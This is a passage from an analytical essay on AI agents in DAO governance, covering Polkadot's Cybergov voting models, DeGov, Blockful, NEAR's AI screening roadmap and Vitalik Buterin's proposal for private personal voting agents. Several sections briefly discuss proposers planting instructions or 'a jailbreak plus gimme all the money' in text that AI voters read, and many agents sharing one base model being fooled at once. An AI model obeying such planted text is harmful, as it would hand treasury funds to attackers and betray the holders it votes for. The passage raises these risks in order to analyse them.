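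This verification doesn't show whether the inputs were complete or the judgment sound. Suppose the cleaning step drops a sentence revealing that the treasury has already paid the wallet team for the same work. All three models approve the request, and every hash matches. Verification would not have stopped the payment, though it would help an investigator find the missing sentence later.

The files also have to stay available. Because Cybergov used ordinary storage, Karim could take them down, leaving a hash on the blockchain with nothing to compare it to. At launch, re-votes caused a smaller problem. All comments on a proposal linked to its latest vote, so a reader who followed the link in an older comment would reach the wrong evidence. Karim planned a script to fix this.

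### Are three models better than one?

Karim wanted three models partly for redundancy and partly because he expected them to be more accurate together. He argued that if each model has a better than even chance of judging soundly, combining three independent judgments makes the right outcome significantly more likely. This is the three-voter case of Condorcet's jury theorem.

Let p be the probability that one model answers a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority is right if all three models are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. Any of the three can be the one that is wrong, so exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). The probability that the majority is right is the sum of these, 3p² − 2p³.

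| Accuracy of each model (p) | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.216 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 |

So Karim is right about the direction, but the gain is modest. It equals p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which peaks at about 0.096 when each model's accuracy, p, is near 0.79. Three models with an accuracy of 0.51 reach only 0.515 as a panel. When accuracy is below 0.5, for example 0.40, the panel does worse than one model alone.

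The formula also requires the models to make their mistakes independently. If three models that are each right 70 percent of the time always fail on the same proposals, they always vote together, and the panel is no more accurate than a single model.

Partial overlap can also eliminate the gain. Suppose half of all proposals are easy, and each model judges those correctly with probability 0.9. The other half are polished pitches from teams that will not deliver, and each model judges those correctly with probability 0.3. Each model is then right 60 percent of the time overall. The panel is right on 97.2 percent of the easy proposals but only 21.6 percent of the polished ones, or 59.4 percent overall. That is slightly worse than a single model and well below the 64.8 percent that the formula gives for p = 0.60, even though the models never influenced one another.

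Cybergov's design makes such overlap likely. All three models read the same cleaned text, so an omission there misleads all of them. Karim said the first version judged whether a proposal looks good, not whether the team has a chance of delivering, which is the weakness in the example. He also worried that language models tend to be agreeable, and instructed his not to be. Models from different companies often share errors, and a proposer could write text to exploit a shared weakness. Karim expected people to try putting instructions to the models in proposals, and had not decided how to handle this when he applied.

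The theorem also assumes a single right answer. Cybergov's models have different priorities, so they can disagree without any of them being mistaken. If a proposal would bring Polkadot new users but make it somewhat less decentralized, the growth model might reasonably vote aye and the security model nay. Two-of-three voting then settles a conflict of values by majority. It also lets the other two models outvote the security model on a dangerous software change, where giving that model a veto might be wiser.

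The option to abstain helps accuracy. Suppose each model is right on 50 percent of proposals, wrong on 20 percent and abstains on 30 percent, so that it is right about 71 percent of the time when it takes a side. If the three are independent, Cybergov takes the right side on 50 percent of proposals and the wrong side on 10.4 percent, so it is right about 83 percent of the time when it votes aye or nay. The drawback is that it abstains on the remaining 39.6 percent of proposals.

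Karim assumed that p was above 0.5 and did not measure it. Some human delegates were doubtful. When the company Clarys.AI asked in *Resubmission* for $130,000 to build an AI tool for Polkadot governance, the delegate group TruthDAO replied that AI might be useful for summaries but did not yet seem capable of supporting sound decisions. Another group, PBA Alumni, voted for the tool but warned that AI might favor certain proposals or proposers because of its training data. The request failed by 28.58 million DOT to 2.15 million. Many of the objections concerned the price, existing alternatives and the tool's lack of integration with the sites people already used, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI judgment.

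### One real vote, and what else is on record

The proposer of referendum 1714 mistakenly submitted it with a faulty pre-image, the code that the network would execute if the referendum passed, and then replaced its text with a note directing readers to referendum 1715. Cybergov's models still had to decide how to vote on 1714.

All three models abstained. In the comment Cybergov posted, Balthazar reasoned that a redirection notice contains no request for resources and carries no strategic value or risk. Melchior called it a procedural placeholder requesting 0 DOT, with nothing to assess for return on investment or efficient use of capital. Caspar called it a correction notice and abstained so as not to "inadvertently endorse or reject a non-issue".

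The models interpreted the note correctly and gave coherent reasons, but the voters acted differently. Subsquare's *Faulty pre-image, sorry! Please disregard* records about 30.73 million DOT against the referendum and 10 DOT in favor. One voter commented that they had voted nay "as requested by the proposer". The short note on Subsquare contains no such request, so the proposer probably made it somewhere the models did not look. Nay was also the more cautious choice, because it helps prevent the faulty code from running. Caspar's stated reasons did not include this, although its job by then seems to have been protecting the network.

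The three priorities made little difference here. Each model concluded that there was nothing to decide because the referendum included no request for money, so a single model would have served as well.

Cybergov's abstention also carried little weight. Polkadot counts ayes and abstentions toward a measure of turnout called support, and Subsquare shows only about 20 DOT of support for this referendum. If Cybergov had abstained with hundreds of thousands of delegated tokens, that figure would have included them.

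The models' reasons differed more in a trial on Paseo, a test network for Polkadot software, though all three abstained again. The proposal, listed on Polkassembly as *AGI achieved on-chain*, was a joke by Cybergov's developer. In it, he announced that he was testing data collection and would test voting next. Melchior responded favorably to the experiment but found no action to approve. Balthazar cited a lack of detail. Caspar took the title literally and objected that this plan for artificial general intelligence in governance lacked economic modeling and safeguards.

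The trial also shows how the published files can be useful. On a test version of Subsquare, these rationales appeared repeatedly under *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot's Treasury*, an unrelated proposal to invest treasury money in other projects' tokens. Each comment linked to its input files, which belonged to proposal 100 on Paseo, so readers could see that the models had been assessing that proposal and hadn't misread the one on the page.

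Karim mentions one more test, in which he asked for money to build a forest on the moon and the models unanimously refused.

| Proposal | Network | Aye | Nay | Abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty referendum 1714 | Polkadot | 0 | 0 | 3 | Rejected almost unanimously |
| "AGI achieved on-chain" | Paseo (test) | 0 | 0 | 3 | No votes of any weight |
| Forest on the moon | Paseo (test) | 0 | 3 | 0 | Not reported |

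These runs are too few and too easy to show how often Cybergov agreed with Polkadot's voters. It took no side on the only real referendum among them. Karim wrote his account just after the system's first vote, so it contains no results either. A researcher could build the full record from Cybergov's vote files and Subsquare's dashboard of delegates' votes. The useful figures would be how often Cybergov abstained, how often it matched the outcome when it took a side, and how that compares with a program that always votes nay or always votes aye. Matching the outcome would show only that Cybergov voted like the majority, not that it was right. To test its judgment, somebody would have to track which funded projects delivered.

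### How the delegation ended

The Foundation ended the whole delegation program, so it did not renew Cybergov's delegation. *Web3 Foundation Ends Decentralized Voices Vote Delegation Program* (Blockchain.News, December 2025) reported that the fifth cohort would be the last for now. That cohort closed on January 15, 2026, after four and a half months, and Subsquare lists no successor. By March the Foundation had also closed its general grants program, according to MEXC's *Web3 Foundation Refocuses on Global Advocacy as Polkadot Ecosystem Reaches Maturity* (2026).

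The human delegates in the cohort lost their delegations too, so the decision is not evidence of what the Foundation thought of Cybergov's votes. Karim had decided to count the project a success if at least one holder other than the Foundation delegated to it within a few months. This goal was modest but sensible, because the Foundation had lent its tokens to support a range of voices, while an ordinary holder would delegate only if they wanted this particular delegate.

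### Agents that listen to the crowd

Cybergov's models judged a proposal without seeing what other people thought of it. DeGov, a company that makes governance software for DAOs, says its DeGov Agent considers community comments and the sentiment in polls as well as the proposal. The company describes the agent in *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, a pitch to the IOTA blockchain's community. It says the agent is already used in ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, and in Lazy Summer Protocol, a service that seeks returns on users' deposits.

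Comments can supply facts that a proposer left out, which is why Event Horizon added forum discussions to what its agents read. Polls are riskier because an agent that follows them adds votes to whichever side is ahead without adding any judgment of its own. If opponents of a proposal lead by 1.1 million votes to 1 million and the agent follows them with 300,000 delegated votes, the lead grows from 100,000 to 400,000, and late supporters need four times as many votes to catch up. A large holder who votes early can also sway the agent's votes.

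DeGov does not give the weight of each input, so the agent may rely on polls only slightly. One simple check is to compare the agent's votes with the side that was leading when it voted, especially on close proposals and those where the lead later changed.

The agent's position on the website could make any such habit matter more. DeGov's *Agent Delegate* (2025) explains that each DAO on the company's platform has one DeGov Agent, which always comes first in the list of delegates. A holder in a hurry may well pick the first name. The agent votes automatically before the deadline, and holders who delegate to it "no longer need to monitor proposals".

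GoverNoun is an agent from contributors to the Ethereum-based Nouns DAO. Internoun's *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5 Application* sought a place on the same light track as Cybergov and described the agent as "lobbyable". Anyone could send it arguments and evidence for or against a proposal, and it would publish which ones had affected its analysis. Open lobbying is easier to scrutinize than private lobbying. But the application also promised that the best arguments would win, not the loudest voices. That depends on a language model being able to tell them apart, even when lobbyists use language models to write their arguments.

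Blockful, a company that develops governance tools, made its agents' preferences explicit instead. Its *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes prototypes for ENS DAO that combine the proposal and the DAO's constitution with a "bias prompt", a published statement of what the agent favors. One agent strongly preferred to fund open-source projects that anyone could use. The agents had already voted onchain in ENS DAO when Blockful published *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO*, in which it invited Arbitrum's members to propose their own biases.

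With blockful's separate agents, a holder who cares mainly about security can delegate to one that shares her view. In Cybergov, two other models could outvote the one focused on security. But blockful ran its agents on its own servers and left verifiable models for later, so a holder could not check that an agent's published prompt had produced its vote.

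## NEAR: AI that screens proposals, and the plan for agents that vote

The agents in Arbitrum and Polkadot voted on proposals as they came. In late 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, planned three AI products, starting with one that assesses proposals before anyone votes. An agent that votes would follow in early 2026, and by the middle of the year another agent would decide who belongs to groups such as committees. The Foundation released a test version of the first product. Its DAO then changed its plans, and the ones it published for 2026 don't mention the other two products.

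The DAO, called House of Stake, opened in a test version in August 2025. Holders lock NEAR, the blockchain's token, to get veNEAR, which gives them votes they can cast themselves or delegate. According to House of Stake's guide for new users, a Screening Committee has seven days to assess a proposal after a forum discussion. Voters then have 14 days to vote, and a Security Council has another seven to veto the result.

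AI was part of the project from the beginning. Lane Rettig joined the Foundation as head of research in December 2024 and announced in *Transitions* that the team was building an assistant for human delegates and an AI delegate that would take part in governance directly. By summer 2025, House of Stake (2025) reported prototypes, including a governance assistant and an agent to help enforce the code of conduct.

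### From more than forty tools to three

Jack Laing led the NEAR Foundation's work on AI governance products. Laing's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* named more than forty tools, from a proposal screener to agents that would coach contributors. Readers told him that it tried to do too much. The final version, the NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, kept three of the tools.

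| Product | Planned for | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal dashboard | Last quarter of 2025 | Evaluate drafts and published proposals for authors and reviewers |
| Delegate agent | First quarter of 2026 | Vote with delegated tokens, using the dashboard's evaluations |
| Manager agent | Second quarter of 2026 | Add and remove members of groups such as committees |

The delegate agent would vote based on the dashboard's evaluations, so any improvement to the dashboard would also improve the delegate. Users could later copy the agent and change its voting criteria, for example by having it follow only expert opinion, and they could rate its votes. Laing expected AI delegates to take years to gain most of the voting power, "if ever".

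One person who replied to the roadmap said it was too early to rely on an agent with much voting power and suggested limiting how much an agent could receive. Arbitrum had imposed such a limit only after its agents had been voting with 7 million tokens for months.

### Why choosing who decides can matter more than a vote

The roadmap described the manager agent as "not about agents making decisions, rather deciding who makes decisions". This description understates the power the agent would have.

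In a committee of five that approves grants by majority, an agent with one seat changes the result only if the other four members split evenly. If each of the four is equally likely to vote either way, that happens 37.5 percent of the time. If three of the five members are strict about spending and two are generous, an agent that controls the membership can remove one strict member for missing meetings and admit a generous one. The generous side then has a majority on every later grant, even though the agent votes on none of them.

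This kind of influence is also harder to detect. Anyone can see which way an onchain vote went, but a removal comes with a reason, which may be a good one. Finding a bias would require comparing many admissions, rejections and removals.

Laing argued that the agent could apply objective criteria to complex information "without ulterior motive". A DAO could then hand decisions to small groups with less fear that insiders would take over those groups. This would be a real benefit, because human committees do appoint their friends. But somebody has to choose the criteria, and the criteria can implicitly favor one side. For instance, a strict attendance rule favors paid delegates over a volunteer engineer who attends only when she knows the subject.

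The draft also described "flash committees", which an agent would assemble for each proposal from the applicants who knew most about it. Applicants would reveal their qualifications to the agent privately. These committees could put better-informed people in charge of each decision, but whoever wrote the agent's prompt could influence individual decisions, and outsiders could not check why the agent had chosen some applicants over others.

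People already hold some of this power in House of Stake. The draft *Co-Created Screening Committee Charter v0.2.0* made its human screening committee responsible for "routing" each proposal to the right decision-making body. Laing's draft suggested that a screening agent might sit on that committee.

The manager agent existed as a prototype. Its developer said in the roadmap thread that it approved or rejected requests to join a group, that members could then receive permission to create proposals and vote on them, and that code carried out the proposals that passed. A participant in NEAR's policy design proposed a more limited role, in which the agent would give delegates badges and the badge holders would elect a representative for each group of stakeholders. People would choose the representatives, but the agent would still decide who could vote in each election. In either case, the most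 useful safeguard would be to let all token holders dismiss the agent, since a committee whose members it had chosen might not want to.

### What authors and reviewers see

Laing and James Waugh released an early test version of the dashboard in late 2025. It imported proposals and replies from the DAO's forum, where, according to the roadmap, poor proposals were likely to waste the most attention.

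The roadmap set out two kinds of criteria. A proposal passed or failed on whether it was clear and complete and followed the template. The dashboard also assessed its alignment with NEAR's mission, vision, values and current priorities. Authors could check a draft against the same criteria before publishing it, and a draft that met the threshold could carry an "AI Screened" label on the forum. The label was separate from the Screening Committee's decision.

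Laing and Waugh's announcement, *AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)*, described software that could summarize proposals and individual replies for reviewers. It could also point out substantive changes between versions of a proposal, so that a delegate who had read the first version would not have to search the second to find, say, a larger budget. For discussions, it could list the main disagreements, unanswered questions and any movement toward consensus. Reviewers could ask a chatbot other questions.

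The criteria call for different kinds of judgment. Software can check fairly reliably whether a proposal has a budget section. Informed members may disagree about whether a project fits NEAR's values, and a model's answer depends on how it interprets a few general sentences. None of the criteria cover whether the team is likely to deliver. Karim had admitted that the first version of Cybergov had the same gap. Laing planned to add author reputation, fact-checking and an analysis of risks and benefits later.

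Early testers mostly found ordinary software problems. One reported that the main chatbot answered a question about Ukrainian history, while the assistant on the proposal pages correctly refused. When asked how to create a proposal, the main chatbot gave general advice instead of House of Stake's procedure. Laing and Waugh responded by letting the chatbot search proposals and consult the DAO's documents.

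Another tester wanted the dashboard to record what happened 30, 60 and 90 days after each decision. That would have been the most valuable addition, because without it nobody can tell whether the proposals the AI rated highly turned out better than the others.

A tool for the Internet Computer, another blockchain, relies less on what proposers write. *AI-Driven Governance & Security for ICP* describes software that finds the code changes behind a proposal and has a language model audit them. The audit can still miss a flaw, but proposers cannot improve its result just by describing their project more attractively.

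### Writing for the evaluator

If authors can check their drafts, a team that forgot its budget can add one before wasting anyone's time. But authors can also keep changing the wording until the evaluator approves. If a weak proposal has an independent 30 percent chance of passing on each attempt, it has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and its label would look the same as one earned on the first try.

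This can happen even when authors mean well. If they notice that drafts score better when the first paragraph mentions NEAR's mission, they will all start to mention it there. Reviewers then learn less from the score, because weak proposals now share these features with strong ones.

In May 2026 an outside consultant asked House of Stake for $60,000 to build another screener. In *Sentinel Governance Screening Engine*, Elco (2026) acknowledged that proposal writers could aim for a high score "without genuine quality", but said the score would show only that a proposal met the formal requirements. The Screening Committee would still judge its merits. This division of work is sensible, and the formal requirements are heavy enough to justify some help. House of Stake's template has 17 sections, with character limits and a table naming exactly one accountable party for each activity.

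But Elco also proposed to measure the tool's success partly by whether scores rose between drafts and average scores rose over six months. Both would also happen if authors had just learned to write what the evaluator scores highly. A better test would be to give reviewers a mix of screened and unscreened proposals, without the scores, and ask which were clearer and more complete.

The delegate agent would have made undeserved scores more harmful. As long as the dashboard only informs people, an undeserved score wastes some of a reviewer's time and may mislead her. Once an agent votes according to the same evaluation, an author who finds wording that passes can also win the agent's votes, and can test that wording privately beforehand. Publishing the number of drafts an author had tried would help reviewers, but if the criteria are open, an author could copy them into another language model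 and practice there.

### What shipped, and the change of course

The dashboard was the only one of the three products that the Foundation released to users. Laing and Waugh had planned to add a preview of the AI delegate before the end of 2025. After the first round of feedback, they stopped adding features so they could polish the existing ones, especially the chatbot, and their next weekly plans no longer included the delegate. Their updates describe people searching for proposals, asking questions and reporting faults, but do not mention any committee decision that relied on the AI's evaluations.

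The wider team was changing too. Rettig wrote in *House of Stake Updates* that the project was separating its governance work from its product work and had a new head of governance. In *Farewell and Thanks*, he announced that he had left the Foundation after about a year. But House of Stake still described itself as "actively developing verifiable AI delegates" when it announced a research partnership with Stanford OpenLab, a university laboratory, that was due to begin in earnest in January 2026.

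By then product planners had other priorities. The NEAR Foundation's quarterly plan for House of Stake in 2026 ranked work by how much more NEAR it might lead holders to lock. It put easier locking and more meaningful types of proposals at the top. The plan covered delegates' experience, onchain execution and transparency, but did not include an AI delegate or manager agent. A budget outline that House of Stake published in spring 2026 mentioned language models only as a way to give developers access to governance data.

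The larger change came with "House of Stake 2.0", whose first season was to run from April 1 to December 31, 2026. House of Stake narrowed its purpose to economic policy, such as how the network issues new tokens and spends its revenue, because it said governance without a clear mandate drifts. It also planned to try a faster proposal process alongside the existing one, which could take more than 30 days.

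Elco's request suggests that the Foundation's dashboard had not become part of the official process by May. He offered to build automated checks into the DAO's voting platform and noted that its roadmap had previously included them.

### Holders who keep their votes

House of Stake also paused its endorsed delegates, whom the Screening Committee had selected and approved. They were supposed to vote at least 80 percent of the time and publish their reasons, according to House of Stake's *delegates and participants*. The DAO had hoped that reliable delegates would persuade more people to lock tokens.

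By March 23, 2026, 425 addresses had locked NEAR, but only 139 of them (32.7 percent) had delegated to another address, and only 56 had chosen an endorsed delegate. House of Stake concluded that people who lock tokens tend to want direct influence, and that those who delegate mostly choose someone they already know. It also found that locked tokens grew much faster while proposals were open for voting, which suggests that people joined because there was something to vote on.

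The figures count addresses, not tokens, so a few large holders could have delegated most of the voting power without affecting the percentages much. They also don't show whether the addresses that kept their votes used them. The 56 addresses that chose an endorsed delegate were 40 percent of those that delegated, so official approval may have mattered more than House of Stake's conclusion suggests.

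They are still discouraging for a single AI delegate that serves many holders. Such a delegate has no existing relationships to draw on, and its main advantage is that it reads everything and never misses a vote. But some of House of Stake's delegates had gathered substantial voting power while abstaining or barely taking part, so their supporters evidently chose them for other reasons.

A personal agent might suit these holders better, because each would keep their own vote and get help using it. But the people who had locked their tokens were probably among NEAR's most committed holders and the least in need of a substitute. Holders who never locked any tokens might want one, but the 425 addresses provide no evidence about them. The easiest way to find out would be to offer a tool that drafts a recommendation for a holder to confirm, since this requires less trust than an agent that votes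 alone.

One commenter on the House of Stake plan warned that holders who cast their own votes might focus on their own influence in ways that reduce debate. The warning also applies to personal agents, because a hundred holders with private assistants can each decide without talking to the others, whereas a human delegate with a hundred supporters has a reason to argue on the forum.

### When proposals and comments cost almost nothing to write

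Elco expected agents to soon be writing unlimited numbers of proposals, but House of Stake's immediate problem was a shortage of proposals worth voting on. By his count, only one proposal outside the DAO's constitutional documents had gone from submission to execution.

The worry is still reasonable, because writing now takes much less time than reading. If an agent produces a proposal in a minute and forty delegates each spend 15 minutes on it, they spend ten hours in total. In a small example on Polkadot, somebody testing an automated system let it submit a real request for 1 DOT and 1 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. The proposer explained the mistake in *Please Vote Nay*, and voters rejected the request.

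Arbitrum's *Proposed Amendment to the Code of Conduct* reported a rise in forum posts that seemed to be largely machine-written, with little or no human review. The posts were rarely malicious, but they repeated earlier points and made useful contributions harder to find. Under the amendment, moderators would remove or redirect poor posts and could eventually suspend people who kept posting them. They would judge a post by its quality and relevance, whether or not AI had written it. The change would take effect after 14 days unless delegates with 5 percent of the delegated voting power objected.

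One member replied that he used AI because English was not his first language, and that the opinions were his own. He had also kept repeating his complaint that the ARB token had too little use, because nobody had given him a meaningful answer. A rule against repetition could let moderators remove criticism of the organizations that run the DAO. Another member asked for a clear definition of low-value content and a way to appeal.

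Asking people to disclose their use of AI may not solve the problem. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for effective altruism, tried this and found that some people disclosed AI use unnecessarily, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 it switched to automatic labels from an AI-text detector, which its moderators had found remarkably accurate. Such a label would not settle the Arbitrum dispute, because it would mark a careful translation and a worthless comment the same way.

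### Polkadot declines to fund Clarys.AI

Clarys.AI offered an assistant to help with the reading. It would search Polkadot's proposals and forum discussions, find similar requests and trace connections between the wallets behind them. This could expose a team that had asked for money twice for the same work. The Clarys.AI team asked the treasury for $256,100 in *CLARYS.AI Beta Product Development*, after the Web3 Foundation had paid for a first version of the assistant.

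In the Subsquare discussion of *CLARYS.AI Beta Product Development*, a supporter pointed to House of Stake as evidence that other networks were already developing AI assistants and delegates. Another commenter noticed that the proposal named OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked whether he could run the model on his own computer. The delegate group PolkaWorld voted against the proposal, which failed. PolkaWorld doubted that people would use the product and advised the team to finish a working prototype before seeking payment.

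The team returned with a more concrete product and a request for $130,000, which voters also rejected. *Resubmission* proposed a public explorer that would be easier to check than what most AI governance projects had offered. It would show related proposals and the source of each claim. It would also test several models every night on 150 standard governance questions and publish their accuracy, cost and use of citations.

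The same text also claimed that AI could save the treasury billions of dollars. TruthDAO replied that the treasury had not yet spent one billion in total, and asked how the team had arrived at its promises of 300 percent higher productivity and 120,000 hours saved. Other delegates expected the team to keep asking for money because it had no plan to earn any. One participant feared that a treasury-funded tool would become a central authority on what proposals meant. The team replied in *Resubmission* that it would publish the relevant code and gradually hand control to the community.

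Polkadot users already had a free assistant, Klara, on Polkassembly, the discussion site that later went into archive mode. WagMedia's *Polkassembly* reported in November 2025 that Klara had reached 1,500 queries. Klara was convenient and got some use, but not enough to keep the site active, whereas Clarys.AI would first have had to bring people to a new site.

### Can AI improve the debate itself?

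Google DeepMind ran the best-known experiment on AI as a mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, and named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in the United Kingdom were placed in small groups, and each person wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to pick a statement, then revised it after the members criticized it.

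The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the discussion. The human mediators were not professionals, so the comparison does not show that the system would outperform a skilled mediator.

In 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation on the area's future and cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 statements. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort and summarize what they had written. Few DAOs get close to that many participants. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, also from 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reported a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read about a discussion run with the help of AI were less willing to join and expected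 a worse discussion than those who read about one run by humans.

In the British experiments and the Kentucky consultation, people wrote the opinions and software organized them. A DAO could use AI in the same way, but it would have to decide how much each member's agreement counts. The Habermas Machine gave each member of a group equal weight. In House of Stake, a statement that 90 of 100 participants accept could still fail if the other ten hold most of the veNEAR.

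Laing's draft roadmap included discussion tools of this kind, as well as agents that would debate one another on behalf of their owners. If the agents found no major disagreement, the DAO could act without consulting people. This would save a lot of time on routine matters, but it would depend on the agents noticing objections that their owners had never written down. Agents as similar as Event Horizon's might miss the same objections. The draft also proposed a veto that only humans could use, which would help if enough of them were still following the DAO's decisions.

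The argument that AI widens debate is strongest when software removes an obstacle for someone who has something to say, as with the Arbitrum member who writes in a second language. Summaries can also help someone who has only ten minutes for a thread of two hundred comments. What Arbitrum reported about its forum supports the opposite argument, that machine text crowds people out. Event Horizon had feared the same result when it decided against posting its agents' comments automatically. Counting comments or active agents can't distinguish the two effects, because both numbers rise either way. A DAO would learn more by counting how many different people raised an objection that led a proposer to change the text.

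Long templates make the problem worse. An author with a three-sentence idea can have a model expand it to fill House of Stake's 17 sections, and a delegate can have another model cut those sections to five lines. If the first model adds a payment schedule that the author never considered and the second omits it, the DAO may approve a commitment that nobody has read.

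## Vitalik Buterin's proposal for private personal voting agents

On February 21, 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed on the social network X that each member of a DAO should have a personal AI agent that votes for them in private. By then, Event Horizon's users had had their own agents for about a year, but the company could read their instructions, and the pool cast all their votes for the winning side. Buterin wanted agents that learn from their owners' private data without exposing it, and votes that nobody can trace to a person.

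Buterin wrote that a DAO has "many thousands of decisions to make" and that most people lack the time or skill to be experts in even one field, as Rodrigues (2026) reports in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*. Delegation saves time, but Buterin called it disempowering because supporters have no influence after they click to delegate. This slightly overstates the problem, since token holders can withdraw a delegation, but only those who follow their delegate's votes would know when to do so.

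According to MEXC's *DAOs still struggle with a fundamental problem, says Vitalik Buterin* (2026), a personal agent would infer its owner's preferences from their writing, conversation history and direct statements, and would cast all the necessary votes. If it was unsure how the owner would vote and thought the issue was important, it would ask them and provide the relevant context.

Buterin also wanted software to pool what members know before they vote. Suppose a DAO is deciding whether to rehire a security auditor. One member knows the auditor missed a serious bug, and another knows of a cheaper firm. If members vote only on what they each know, the auditor probably keeps the job. If "public conversation agents" first collect both facts and show them to all members, the vote may go the other way. Members would have to trust whoever runs this software not to leave a fact out.

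### How the idea developed

The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024) summarizes a January 2024 essay in which Buterin sorted combinations of AI and cryptocurrency into four kinds. AI could be a participant in a system, an interface to it, part of its rules, or the thing the system is built to produce. He thought the most promising approach was to keep a system's rules roughly as they were and let AIs participate. He thought a single, decentralized AI that other applications would trust was the hardest to get right. Personal voting agents are AI participants, since they vote in a person's place under the existing rules.

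In September 2025 Buterin warned against letting an AI allocate funding, writing that people would plant "a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever the AI might read it. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* describes his alternative, an open market to which different developers contribute models. Anyone could call for a spot check, in which a human jury, helped by language models, would evaluate a contributed model.

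The Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, has tested a related design. *Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment*, by the head of the Foundation's work on AI and public goods, compares the design to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but time for only 100. People judge a sample, and competing models handle the rest. The Foundation ran two such competitions, one to divide funding among Ethereum's core open-source software projects and one to identify wallets that belong to bots.

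By January 2026, Buterin was calling for "different and better DAOs" and had named the two obstacles that his February proposal addresses, lack of privacy and decision fatigue. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) quotes him saying that governance without privacy "becomes a social game". Decision fatigue means that people who have to decide something every week take part eagerly for the first month and then lose interest.

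On February 2 Buterin divided governance into two layers, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. A market would carry out decisions and reward those who were right, while a second layer, free of financial motives, would set the goals. He did not want token voting to set these goals, because token holders do not represent a plurality of opinions and anyone can buy up tokens. Personal agents would not fix this, because a fund with a million tokens would still have a million votes.

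Two days before his proposal, Buterin criticized a developer's self-directed agent for "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. An agent that votes without asking its owner also lengthens that distance, so his proposal is consistent with the criticism only if the agent asks at the right times.

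The September warning also applies to personal agents, because every agent in a DAO reads the same proposals. An attacker would have to fool a thousand agents instead of one, but a single text might fool them all if they run on the same base model. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) worried about this uniformity and said that the twenty or so available models "really are more like three". He also advised people to limit what an agent may do alone and to consider requiring confirmation from the owner or an independent model.

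### When should an agent ask its owner?

Buterin stated his rule in words, but it can be written as a comparison of costs. Let p be the chance that the agent would vote differently from how its owner would after reading the proposal, q the chance that this one vote decides the result, D the damage if the wrong side wins, and c the cost of the owner's attention. If the owner would answer correctly, the agent should ask when

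p × q × D > c.

The small holder from the beginning has 200 tokens worth $5 each and a one in ten thousand chance of deciding a vote. She values half an hour at $10, so answering a two-minute question from her agent costs her 67 cents. A wasteful proposal would cost her $10, and her agent has a 30 percent chance of misjudging what she wants. If the agent doesn't ask, her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.0001 × $10, or 0.03 cents, so asking would cost her over two thousand times as much.

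Even if the proposal would make her tokens worthless and the agent could only vote by coin toss, her expected loss would be five cents. An agent that counted only her own money would therefore never ask her anything.

The result changes if the agent counts the losses of all token holders. If 10 million tokens exist, a 1 percent fall in price costs them $500,000 in total.

| Proposal | Chance the agent misjudges | Expected loss to her | Expected loss to all holders | Worth a 67-cent question, counting all holders? |
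|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee change that could lower the price by 0.01 percent | 5% | 0.00005 cents | 2.5 cents | No |
| Grant that could lower the price by 1 percent | 30% | 0.03 cents | $15 | Yes |
| Rule change that could make the token worthless | 1% | 0.1 cents | $50 | Yes |

The rule change shows a weakness in Buterin's wording. He wanted the agent to ask its user when it is unsure and the issue is important, so an agent that is 99 percent sure would not ask, however important the issue. Multiplying the chance of error by the possible damage works better, because even a small chance of error matters when the damage could be enormous.

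But few people value strangers' money as much as their own. If she counts a dollar lost by others as one cent, the expected losses from the grant and the rule change shrink to 15 and 50 cents, and the agent asks about neither, but if she counts it as five cents, the agent asks about both. So the agent has to estimate how much its owner values other people's money as well as how she would vote. She may also care about voting the right way whatever the result, which would be another reason to ask.

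The chance that her vote decides the outcome matters just as much. In a DAO where two or three large delegates decide most proposals, that chance might be one in ten million, and the expected loss from the grant would fall to 1.5 cents even if she valued everyone's money as much as her own.

Agents that share a base model may all misread a proposal in the same way. If 10,000 holders with 200 votes each use such agents, the mistake would affect 2 million votes. Asking all the holders about the proposal would cost about $6,700 of their time. Asking 200 at random would cost $133 and would probably reveal a common misreading, provided the agents could share the answers.

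If Buterin is right about decision fatigue, each question an agent asks also makes its owner less receptive to the next. An agent might do better with a limit of, say, three questions a month, used on the proposals with the highest expected loss. It would still have to notice when something had become important. *Slaying the Dragon* warns that agents confined to a DAO's own information could miss changes in the wider economy, as could owners who trust their agents too much.

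Besides answering questions, a user has to set up the agent and check it. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* cites research suggesting that AI in governance probably just moves people's effort from the activity itself to managing the bots. If the small holder spends an hour setting up her agent and ten minutes a month checking it, she spends three hours in the first year, enough to read six proposals herself. The agent saves her time only if she would otherwise have read more than six. Most token holders read none, so an agent would be extra work for them, though it would cast votes that reflect their views.

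### Markets that pay for useful proposals

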